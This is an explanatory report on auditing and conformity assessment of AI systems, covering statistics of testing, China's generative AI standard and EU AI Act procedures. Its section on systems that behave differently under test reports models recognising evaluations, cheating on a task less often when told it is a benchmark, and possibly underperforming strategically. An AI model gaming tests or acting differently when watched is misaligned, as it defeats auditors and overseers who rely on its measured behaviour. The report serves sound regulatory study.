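# Checking AI systems for regulatory compliance at reasonable cost: audits and conformity assessment

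## What it means to check an AI system against a rule

Checking an AI system for regulatory compliance means finding out whether the system, or the company behind it, meets legal requirements. Governments have long run such checks on aircraft, electrical goods, food and company accounts, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields. The checker can test the system, read the company's records or question its staff, and may be the company itself, a customer, a government agency or a specialist private firm. Every kind of check takes time and money and still misses some violations, so whoever writes an AI rule also has to decide how much certainty is worth the expense.

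Two imagined companies show the range of systems to be checked. One sells employers a CV-screening tool that ranks job applicants or rejects some of them. The other is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. US state laws identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The screening tool does one job, and the harm to look for is fairly clear, since it may reject qualified women or older people, for example. The frontier developer's models do many jobs, and the risks include writing faulty code, helping with cyberattacks and being stolen.

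### From a legal requirement to a consequence

A complete check links a legal requirement to a testable criterion, then to evidence, a conclusion and a consequence. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes much the same sequence for ordinary goods. Someone examines the product against specified requirements, someone decides from the evidence whether it meets them, and if it does, someone issues a statement saying so. Later checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid.

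For the CV tool, the law may contain only a general ban on discrimination by hiring software, which is too vague to test. Somebody has to turn it into a criterion, for example that the tool must put women forward at no less than 80% of the rate for men over a stated set of applications. The tool's results on those applications are the evidence. An assessor compares them with the threshold and reaches a conclusion. The firm may then be allowed to sell the tool, required to repair it, or fined. If the law attaches no consequence to the conclusion, the firm can carry on as before.

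Much of the argument should be about the criterion, because it gives vague legal wording a practical meaning. Technical standards often supply the criterion. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) separates standards, which set the requirement, from assessment procedures, which give the test method for each requirement. Its examples of procedures include one from the engineering body IEEE for testing the robustness of image recognition services and an Indian one for rating fairness.

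A precise criterion can still fail to cover what matters. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a standard meant to make a coffee pot electrically safe is inadequate if it covers only the cord and not the heating element. Testing only the CV tool's scoring model would be similarly inadequate, because the employer's cut-off score determines who gets an interview.

A check can also fail after the evidence has been collected. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The audits met the relevant standard and found false positives and false negatives, but most of the reports did not call these errors failures. One report described the false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", the program under audit, and another advised analysts to "exhibit caution". None of the reports treated an error as unacceptable. The standard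 stressed that such studies establish the software's limitations, but it did not require laboratories to specify the limitations they found, and no criterion required the auditors to reach an unfavourable conclusion from unfavourable evidence.

The evidence needed to check compliance depends on the type of requirement. An outcome requirement concerns what a system does or causes, such as a maximum error rate. A process requirement concerns what a company must do, document or maintain, such as assessing risks before release or keeping logs, whatever the system's results. Carnahan and Phelps draw a related contrast with water pipes. A performance standard sets the pressure that a pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, while a design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave room for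 innovation. A process requirement is not quite a design standard, since it applies to the company rather than the product, but it has a similar weakness. A company can follow it fully and still release a faulty product. However, an auditor can check a process requirement now. A rule that a frontier developer's model must never contribute to a catastrophe is an outcome requirement, and waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is not an acceptable way to check it.

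### Evaluation, audit, inspection and certification

People use these words loosely, especially "audit". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain, defines most of them. AI researchers usually call a test an "evaluation".

| Term | Meaning | For the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test or measurement of a model or system | A laboratory runs past applications through the tool and counts rejections by sex and age |
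| Inspection | An examination of a product or installation against requirements, often with professional judgement | An expert looks at how an employer has set up the tool |
| Audit | A systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | An auditor weighs the test results and the firm's records against the legal threshold and reports whether the tool meets it |
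| Declaration | The maker's own statement that the product meets the requirements | The vendor signs a statement |
| Certification | A third party's statement that the product meets the requirements | An outside body issues a certificate |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessor is competent | An accreditation body vouches for the certifier |

The distinction between evaluation and audit matters most for AI. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) produce evidence about what a model does, whereas audits and certification check an existing claim. An evaluation of the CV tool produces a number. An auditor would check whether the laboratory used suitable job applications and whether it tested the version on sale, and would then have to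 reach a conclusion.

Much of what researchers publish as AI auditing measures a system without reaching a verdict on it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits of AI as part of larger systems. Fewer than half used the word "auditor". About 53% produced quantitative metrics and about 34% a pass-or-fail or similar verdict, while only 3.4% led to a standard or certificate. The paper compares this work with aerospace practice, which requires independent external auditors, a traceable process under a recognised standard, and tests at the level where the fault would arise. One document in the review was presented as an audit of systems that classify melanoma but measured only the model.

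Aerospace sets a high standard, and not every definition of an audit requires independence. An older ISO/IEC text, quoted by Carnahan and Phelps, called an audit "systematic, independent, documented", but the 2020 edition requires only that the evaluation be objective. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for examinations of both technology and process. When a law requires an audit, readers therefore have to check what the term means in that law.

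"Conformity assessment" has a wide and a narrow sense. ISO/IEC defines it as any demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, which covers nearly everything in the table. In product law, including the EU's AI Act, it is a procedure that the maker or an outside body completes before a product goes on sale or into use.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest as a user, like an employer that tests the CV tool before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The category depends on who controls the check, not who employs the examiner. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who carries out an internal audit on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. According to *Mapping General-Purpose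 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. If the institution buying the AI directs the reviewer, that is a second-party check, even though the reviewer is an outsider.

Regulators don't fit neatly into the categories of first, second and third party. ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers among its second-party examples, while an archived NIST page, *Learn the Basics*, puts government in a separate category. Using the term "regulator" instead of a party label avoids the problem.

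Self-checking is the norm in AI rules. Of the 136 provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction study, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some do both and let the company choose. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration suitable where a breach would do little harm, where penalties deter violations, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. A faulty CV-screening tool can be switched off, although the rejected applicants may never learn what happened. The case for self-checking is weaker for frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to the conflict of interest in a company judging whether a model is safe while racing to release it. They also acknowledge that outsiders, though more credible, often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

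### What a pass is worth

An assessor can pass a system that breaks the rule (a false pass) or reject one that meets it (a false fail). ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) calls the risks of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, after the people who bear the loss. With the CV tool, a false pass hurts applicants and a false fail hurts the vendor.

How far to trust a pass depends on the audit's accuracy and also on how common violations were to begin with. Suppose that 10% of systems break the rule, and that the audit catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems:

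| | Break the rule | Meet the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit passes | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Audit fails | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 systems that pass the audit, 20 (about 2.3%) still break the rule. Before the audit, a buyer faced a 10% chance of getting a system that breaks the rule, so a pass cuts that risk by more than three quarters. A fail is much less conclusive. Of the 125 systems that fail, 80 (64%) break the rule and the other 45 (36%) comply.

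The same audit gives different results in a different market. In general, if a share *b* of systems break the rule, the audit catches a share *d* of them and wrongly fails a share *f* of the sound ones, then the share of passing systems that break the rule is

*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

When *b* is 40%, about 12% of passing systems are bad, so a certificate is much less reassuring than before. When *b* is 2%, a pass is almost always right, but only about a quarter of failing systems are bad, so it makes sense to investigate a fail further before imposing a penalty. These figures are invented, and a regulator will rarely know the real ones for a new kind of AI system.

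An assessor can trade one error for the other, passing bad tools or failing good ones, by moving the pass mark. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, explains that this choice arises because conformity depends on the true value of a property, but the assessor has only a measured one. If the legal limit is a 5% error rate and the assessor passes only tools that measure below 4%, fewer bad tools get through and more good ones fail. Reducing both errors together requires better measurement. The obvious way to get it is to use larger samples, but they are expensive.

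### The cost of meeting a rule and the cost of proving it

Disputes about regulatory burden often confuse compliance costs with assurance costs. Compliance cost is what a company spends to meet a requirement. Assurance cost is what the company, the assessor and the state spend to show that the company has met it. If the CV tool rejects too many older applicants, collecting better data and retraining the model are compliance costs, of the kind that OECD guidance (2014) calls "substantive compliance costs". The auditor's fee, the staff hours spent assembling records and the weeks spent waiting for the report are assurance costs.

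The difference between compliance costs and assurance costs matters when somebody proposes to drop an audit. A firm that would keep meeting the rule without the audit saves only the assurance cost. A firm that breaks the rule may save much more, because nobody now makes it repair the tool, but this harms applicants. When a company complains that an audit would cost it millions, some of that may be the cost of complying with the rule. Process requirements blur the distinction somewhat, because keeping logs is a compliance cost that also makes compliance cheaper to prove.

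How much to spend on proving compliance is a matter of judgement. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, use the term "confidence point" for the level of confidence that balances the risk and consequences of a breach against what it costs everyone to demonstrate conformity. They say an agency estimates this point rather than calculating it, by asking whether the industry has a record of breaches, whether penalties deter, and how likely a recall is. World Trade Organization rules set a similar standard for imports, under which a country may not apply its checks more strictly than it needs for adequate confidence, given the risks. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with the level of assurance, and think automation will reduce only some of them.

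### Why AI is harder to check than most products

A water pipe has one job, changes little after it leaves the factory, and behaves the same way on the test bench as in the street. General AI models differ in all three respects. Their uses are open-ended, so no test can cover them as a pressure test covers a pipe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to foresee how people will use or misuse a system after its release. Even the CV tool may be hard to check, because its vendor may have built it on a frontier developer's model and would then be responsible for a component it cannot inspect. Brundage and colleagues even argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

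Developers constantly adjust models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They also expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically, which would make the evidence auditors collect unreliable.

Secrecy is a further obstacle, and sometimes a legitimate one. Developers keep training methods from competitors and withhold details of chemical and biological threats that would help an attacker. The public therefore cannot do the checking, and someone with access has to do it for them.

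Even an assessor with full access may not know what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and sees little agreement on which risks matter most. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents, which were intended to assess 33 qualities between them, including fairness, robustness and trust, with an average of seven per document. They also cite earlier research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. For the CV tool, the full system includes the employer's cut-off score and the recruiter who reads the ranking.

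## Testing outcomes and checking processes

The direct way to check an outcome requirement is to run the system many times and count the failures. If a rule says that a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice in no more than 1% of its answers, a tester collects questions, has experts read the chatbot's answers and calculates the percentage that are dangerous. This becomes very expensive when failures are rare, which is one reason regulators so often check a company's procedures instead of its results.

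### How many trials a clean result needs

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failure. The failure rate could still be well above zero, since a system that fails once in a hundred uses will get through 50 trials without a failure more often than not. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of being fooled, so they need enough trials to make (1 − *p*)^*n* no larger than 0.05. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives

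*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The top of this fraction is close to −3, and for small *p* the bottom is close to −*p*, so the answer is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer, the first row takes about 25 hours and the last about 2,500, more than a year's work for one person. Even the failure rate in the last row may be too high. A chatbot that answers ten million questions a day and fails in 0.01% of them fails 1,000 times a day. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, a tester would need about three billion trials.

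A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% is well within a 1% limit, but it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Allowing one failure lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting this system to about 8%, but the tester then needs 473 trials to keep the same protection against passing bad systems.

The tester has to set these numbers before testing begins. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If its developer can rerun the test with fresh trials and report only a run with no failures, the chance of getting such a run within 14 attempts is about 50%. Readers of the final report couldn't tell that this had happened unless the developer had to keep a record of every run.

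### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. AI tests often violate both assumptions.

Trials are not independent when a tester writes a few scenarios and generates many variations on each. A model that handles one variation correctly will probably handle the next correctly too, so the extra trials add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 100 scenarios, 30 variations on each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to roughly 194 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 1.5%, but may believe the limit is 0.1%.

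The second assumption fails when the test cases differ from the cases the system meets in use. A vendor might test its CV-screening tool on applications for office jobs and then sell it to a warehouse operator. More trials of the same kind would only make the results for office jobs more precise. Deliberate misuse is a worse problem. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack searches for wording that works, and can then reuse it or pass it on. A low average failure rate across ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence that a model resists attackers.

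The formula also holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If the graders catch only 80% of failures, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 373 clean trials instead of 299. That correction works only if someone knows the graders' error rate, and the graders may be missing one kind of failure entirely.

### Comparing two groups

Many outcome requirements concern a difference between groups. For hiring, the usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb they adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. New York City's bias audit law also uses the ratio.

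Suppose that the CV tool puts forward 50 of 200 men (25%) and 40 of 200 women (20%). The impact ratio is 20/25, or 0.80, so the tool just passes. But if it had put forward five fewer women, the ratio would have been 0.70, and with five more it would have been 0.90. A confidence interval shows how much of this could be chance. For selection rates *a* and *b*, with *n* applicants in each group, statisticians usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale:

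ln(*a*/*b*) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − *a*)/(*na*) + (1 − *b*)/(*nb*)].

With 200 applicants per group, the square root is 0.187, and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 1.15. The data are compatible with a tool that selects women at little more than half the rate of men, or with one that slightly favours them. With 20,000 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.77 and 0.83.

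Even this larger sample does not show whether the tool meets the rule, because the measured ratio is exactly at the threshold. Testing takes less data when the ratio is further from the threshold. If the men's rate stays at 25%, a measured ratio of 0.85 requires about 7,000 applicants per group before the whole interval lies above 0.80, while a ratio of 0.90 requires about 1,800. A small employer may not get that many applicants in a decade. If a regulator required the whole interval to lie above 0.80, most small employers would fail, however well their tools performed.

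For audits of this kind, the amount of data matters more than seeing inside the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found this for estimates of a similar gap between groups.

An impact ratio can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. If a tool that screens out only obviously unsuitable applications passes 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio is 0.98, even though the tool rejects women twice as often. The ratio also doesn't reflect whether the people selected deserved it. A tool that picked men on merit and women at random could have a ratio of 1.00. Specialists call this the problem of measurement validity, which is whether a number represents what the rule is meant to control. Larger samples reduce random error but don't improve validity.

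### China's test for generative AI

China applies an outcome test to chatbots and other generative AI services that companies offer to the public. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, set out the first version in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

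Both documents list 31 safety risks. Some, such as discrimination and the disclosure of personal data, are familiar elsewhere, while others reflect Chinese political censorship. The provider puts test questions to its model, and under the national standard at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The 2024 version called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions to draw from. According to Tech Jack Solutions' online summary of the thresholds for filing a service with China's internet regulator, the sample is 1,000 questions. The summary also describes a separate refusal test, in which the provider keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should decline and tries 300 of them, of which the model must refuse at least 95%.

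A provider could pass these tests with a model that refused nearly everything, so the standard also requires the model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" content. The 2024 version capped wrongful refusals at 5%. This design is sensible because it measures wrongful refusals as well as failures to refuse.

A pass gives less assurance than it appears to. When a model gives 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 88% to 92%. A model whose true rate of unacceptable answers is 11%, which breaks the rule, would still pass about one time in six. The test also combines very different risks into a single pass rate. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 categories, a model could give an unacceptable answer to every question in three of them and still pass.

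The failure rate in normal use should be lower than the 10% the standard allows, because the standard defines a test question bank as a collection of questions capable of causing risky output. The test can't show how much lower. The standard also suggests that providers use a question bank to improve the model and then retest it. This is good engineering, but if a provider later takes its assessment questions from the same bank, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

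Under the TC260 document, providers also conduct their own safety assessments and submit the reports when they file their services with the authorities. A pass therefore means that the provider reports acceptable answers from its model to nine-tenths of a known type of question. The test helps catch careless providers, and the regulator can repeat it cheaply, but it provides little evidence about rare or severe harms. The 2024 document included a general provision that providers should pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass rate for these risks.

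The Chinese standard includes a numerical test of outcomes, but much of it covers providers' processes. Providers must train and examine the people who label their data, record where the data came from and put a named person in charge of intellectual property.

### Systems that behave differently under test

All of this assumes that a system behaves in a test as it does in use. In the 2010s, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash argue in *The Law of the Test* (2017) that this weakness is built into performance-based regulation. A manufacturer may have a legal duty to keep the air clean, but in practice it has to pass the test, and a predictable test encourages designs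 that pass without achieving the test's purpose.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may pick up a similar ability from its training without anyone intending it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a pre-release test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

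A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. An auditor needs invariance. According to cheema, Anthropic has tried hard to measure awareness in Mythos 5.2 but has published little about how far, or in which direction, it changes the model's behaviour.

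A small experiment with a related model suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Even so, an auditor who had seen only the 7% figure would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated when the prompt didn't mention a benchmark.

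Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. In the tests, an AI agent working on a long task must respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's true purpose shifted the scores substantially in one direction, and naming a false purpose shifted them in the other. A model that misidentifies a test's purpose may therefore fail it while behaving acceptably with customers.

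An auditor therefore cannot correct for test awareness by marking every score down. It is better to measure how much the model's behaviour changes under test, either by running the same task with and without signs of a test or by comparing test results with records of real use. Both methods are incomplete, because the auditor can remove only the signs that somebody has thought of, and records of real use exist only after release. Running more trials doesn't solve the problem either. If the model detects the test in all of 30,000 runs, the results give a precise estimate only of how it behaves when tested.

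### Why regulators turn to processes

*Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which government steps in. Government can require a company to plan (management-based regulation), tell it which equipment or methods to use (technology-based), or set a standard for its results (performance-based). Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice should depend on how alike the regulated companies are and how easily the regulator can measure results. If companies are alike, government can prescribe one good method for all of them. If it can measure results at reasonable cost, it can set a performance standard and let companies choose the method. Management-based rules may be the best option left when companies differ widely and their results are hard to measure.

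Food safety is a well-known example of checking processes as well as testing outcomes. Dangerous bacteria may be present in one batch of meat and absent from the next, and testing destroys the food, so an inspector cannot test it all. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), each company identifies the points in production where contamination could arise, sets limits for them, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitors them and records the results. The inspector examines the plan and the records. A sausage factory and a fish cannery can follow the same rule with different plans.

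On this analysis, a performance standard is a reasonable option for the CV tool, at least where it handles enough applications. It would poorly suit a frontier developer's most serious risks, because the failures that matter would be rare and testing can be unreliable. Developers also use different methods and change them often, so a rule prescribing specific methods would soon be out of date. The remaining option is to require developers to assess risks, set limits, keep records and respond when something goes wrong. The quality management duties in the EU's AI Act are of this kind.

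Before any harm occurs, an auditor can check whether a company has followed process rules. The records these rules produce also make outcome tests more trustworthy. A complete log of test runs would show whether a company had run a test 14 times and reported only one clean result. A record of where the test cases came from would show whether the vendor of a hiring tool had left out warehouse jobs.

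The main objection to checking processes is that companies can produce the paperwork without reducing the risk. An auditor can easily confirm that a risk assessment exists, is dated and is signed by the right person. Judging whether the assessment is any good is much harder, and may take the same expertise, and some of the same testing, as checking the outcome directly. A lenient regulator or a hurried auditor will check only that the document is there and signed. Companies also have more reason to plan well for some risks than for others. A food producer loses customers if its products make them ill, but a vendor whose hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants may lose none, because the employer who pays for the tool never learns how well those applicants would have done the job.

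There is some evidence that planning rules work. During the 1990s, 14 US states had laws that required factories to draw up plans for reducing toxic chemicals but generally did not require them to carry the plans out. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants and found that those under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than the others. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the plans led managers to the cheap improvements first and those ran out. The study was possible because American factories already had to report their toxic releases each year. No comparable record exists for most harms from AI, so a similar rule for AI developers could fail for years without anyone being able to show it.

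Performance standards have also failed for reasons other than cheating. In 1991 New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code that required builders to keep water out but let them choose how. Thousands of homes later leaked and rotted. Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) argues that freedom over methods has to come with strong accountability for results, which New Zealand lacked. The damage was easy to see, but it appeared years after an inspector had approved the house, when the owner might no longer find a solvent builder to sue. A performance standard for AI would have the same weakness wherever harm appears slowly, as it might with a tool that advises on children's education.

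### An assessment that combines the two

Few assessment tools for AI examine both process and outcome. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* presents one that does and describes its first trials. An outside assessor interviews everyone from the managers who commissioned a system to its users and the people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then gives each stage of the system's life two grades, one for process and one for outcome, on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". At the planning stage, for example, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how staff do the job today, and the outcome grade depends on whether the AI system fits the work better than the existing arrangement. The lowest overall grade is for systems the assessor had too little access to judge, so a company cannot improve its result by withholding evidence.

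The researchers tried the tool on software that tagged business documents for a large private firm and on a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, interviewing 11 people in total. At the firm, they learned that managers had pushed the project partly to be seen doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. The project's designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the system had no way to find out how it affected the people seeking help. A test of the model's accuracy would probably have missed both problems.

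These trials support only the process half of the tool. The researchers collected no outcome data (training data or the models' measured performance) in either case, which they attribute to the general difficulty outsiders have in getting such material. They also don't try to show that a better process leads to a better outcome, because they treat this as widely accepted. The American factory study suggests that the premise is plausible, but a regulator would need to know whether it is true before accepting good process as a substitute for good results.

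Evidence about the process was also lost over time. Staff had left both projects, three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and one interviewee struggled to recall work from long before. The researchers conclude that if there is only enough money for one assessment, it may do the most good at the start, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. This is reasonable advice for improving a system, but a regulator who followed it would have no evidence about the finished product.

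Six specialists in auditing and governance also commented on the tool after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it sound, though one thought it too general and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, where outcome tests are also weakest. A third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for an outside assessment. The researchers say that properly testing the tool's effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years, comparing organisations that used the tool and acted on its advice with others that carried on as before.

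## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems mainly through process requirements. Providers must show that a system meets these requirements before they sell it, and in most cases they make that judgement themselves. No provider has had to do this yet, because the first high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027. The best evidence about how the procedure will work comes from medical devices, which the EU has regulated in a similar way for decades.

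Under the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The vendor of the CV-screening tool is therefore a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer.

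### Taking the CV tool through the procedure

The vendor first has to classify the tool. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I of the Act and needs a third-party assessment under that law. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including filtering job applications), essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

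A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so the program would not qualify if it also evaluated applicants from their personal data. The provider decides whether a system is exempt, and a system wrongly exempted skips conformity assessment altogether. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on when the exemption applies.

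For risk management, the vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act does not supply the thresholds, so a careful vendor might require a measured impact ratio of at least 0.90 among 2,000 applicants of each sex, while a less careful one might accept 0.80 among 200 and describe that as appropriate.

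The data must also suit the tool's purpose, so a vendor that sells to warehouse operators needs data from applications for warehouse jobs. Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law specially protects. The Act lets the vendor use such data under strict security if no other data would work, and requires the vendor to delete it afterwards.

The vendor records all this in the technical documentation, along with the tool's purpose, design choices, known limitations and arrangements for human oversight. It must include all test reports, signed and dated, so it should show failed tests as well as successful ones. If the tool runs on another company's model, the two companies need a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor will get.

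The technical documentation describes one AI system, while the quality management system required by Article 17 covers how the company works: who approves a design, how staff handle data, when they test and what they do after an incident.

The assessment itself follows Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control. The vendor makes three checks:

- that its quality management system meets Article 17;
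- that the tool, as the technical documentation describes it, meets the Act's requirements;
- that the actual design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

No outside party takes part in the Annex VI assessment. Annex VI does not require the employees who assess the tool to be different from those who built it, and the vendor sends the technical documentation to the authorities only if they request it.

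The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance, and adds the CE marking also found on toys and electrical goods. On the CV tool, the marking means only that the vendor has declared the tool compliant, though buyers could easily mistake it for a certificate. The vendor also registers the tool in an EU database, where the public can read the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. The test results stay with the vendor, which must keep the documentation for ten years.

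After the sale, the vendor has to collect evidence on how the tool performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by the tool would too. But someone has to notice the discrimination before it can be reported, and a pattern of unfair rejections may take longer to emerge than the six-month minimum for which the Act requires companies to keep the tool's automatic logs. If the vendor makes a substantial modification to the tool, it has to assess the tool again.

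### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines who judges each kind of high-risk system.

| System | Procedure | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications" | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
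| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |
| Machinery | Machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements | Whoever machinery law specifies |

These biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits, or infer their emotions. If police or immigration authorities will use one, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

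Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have failed. A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product, with periodic audits in between. Much of this is still document review, but the notified body, unlike the provider, does not lose a sale if the system fails.

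The AI Act treats most software that helps radiologists find tumours as high-risk because such products already need a notified body under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The notified body checks the AI and medical requirements in a single assessment. When a product also falls under Annex III, its manufacturer still follows the product procedure. For example, software that prioritises emergency patients can be both a medical device and an Annex III system, in which case the medical device procedure applies.

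Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Toy law often allows this, but a toymaker whose product contains high-risk AI keeps the option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, but these terms are too vague to test against. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission requests them, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission then checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law. If so, according to its *General FAQ*, the Commission arranges for a reference to the standard to be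 published in the EU's Official Journal.

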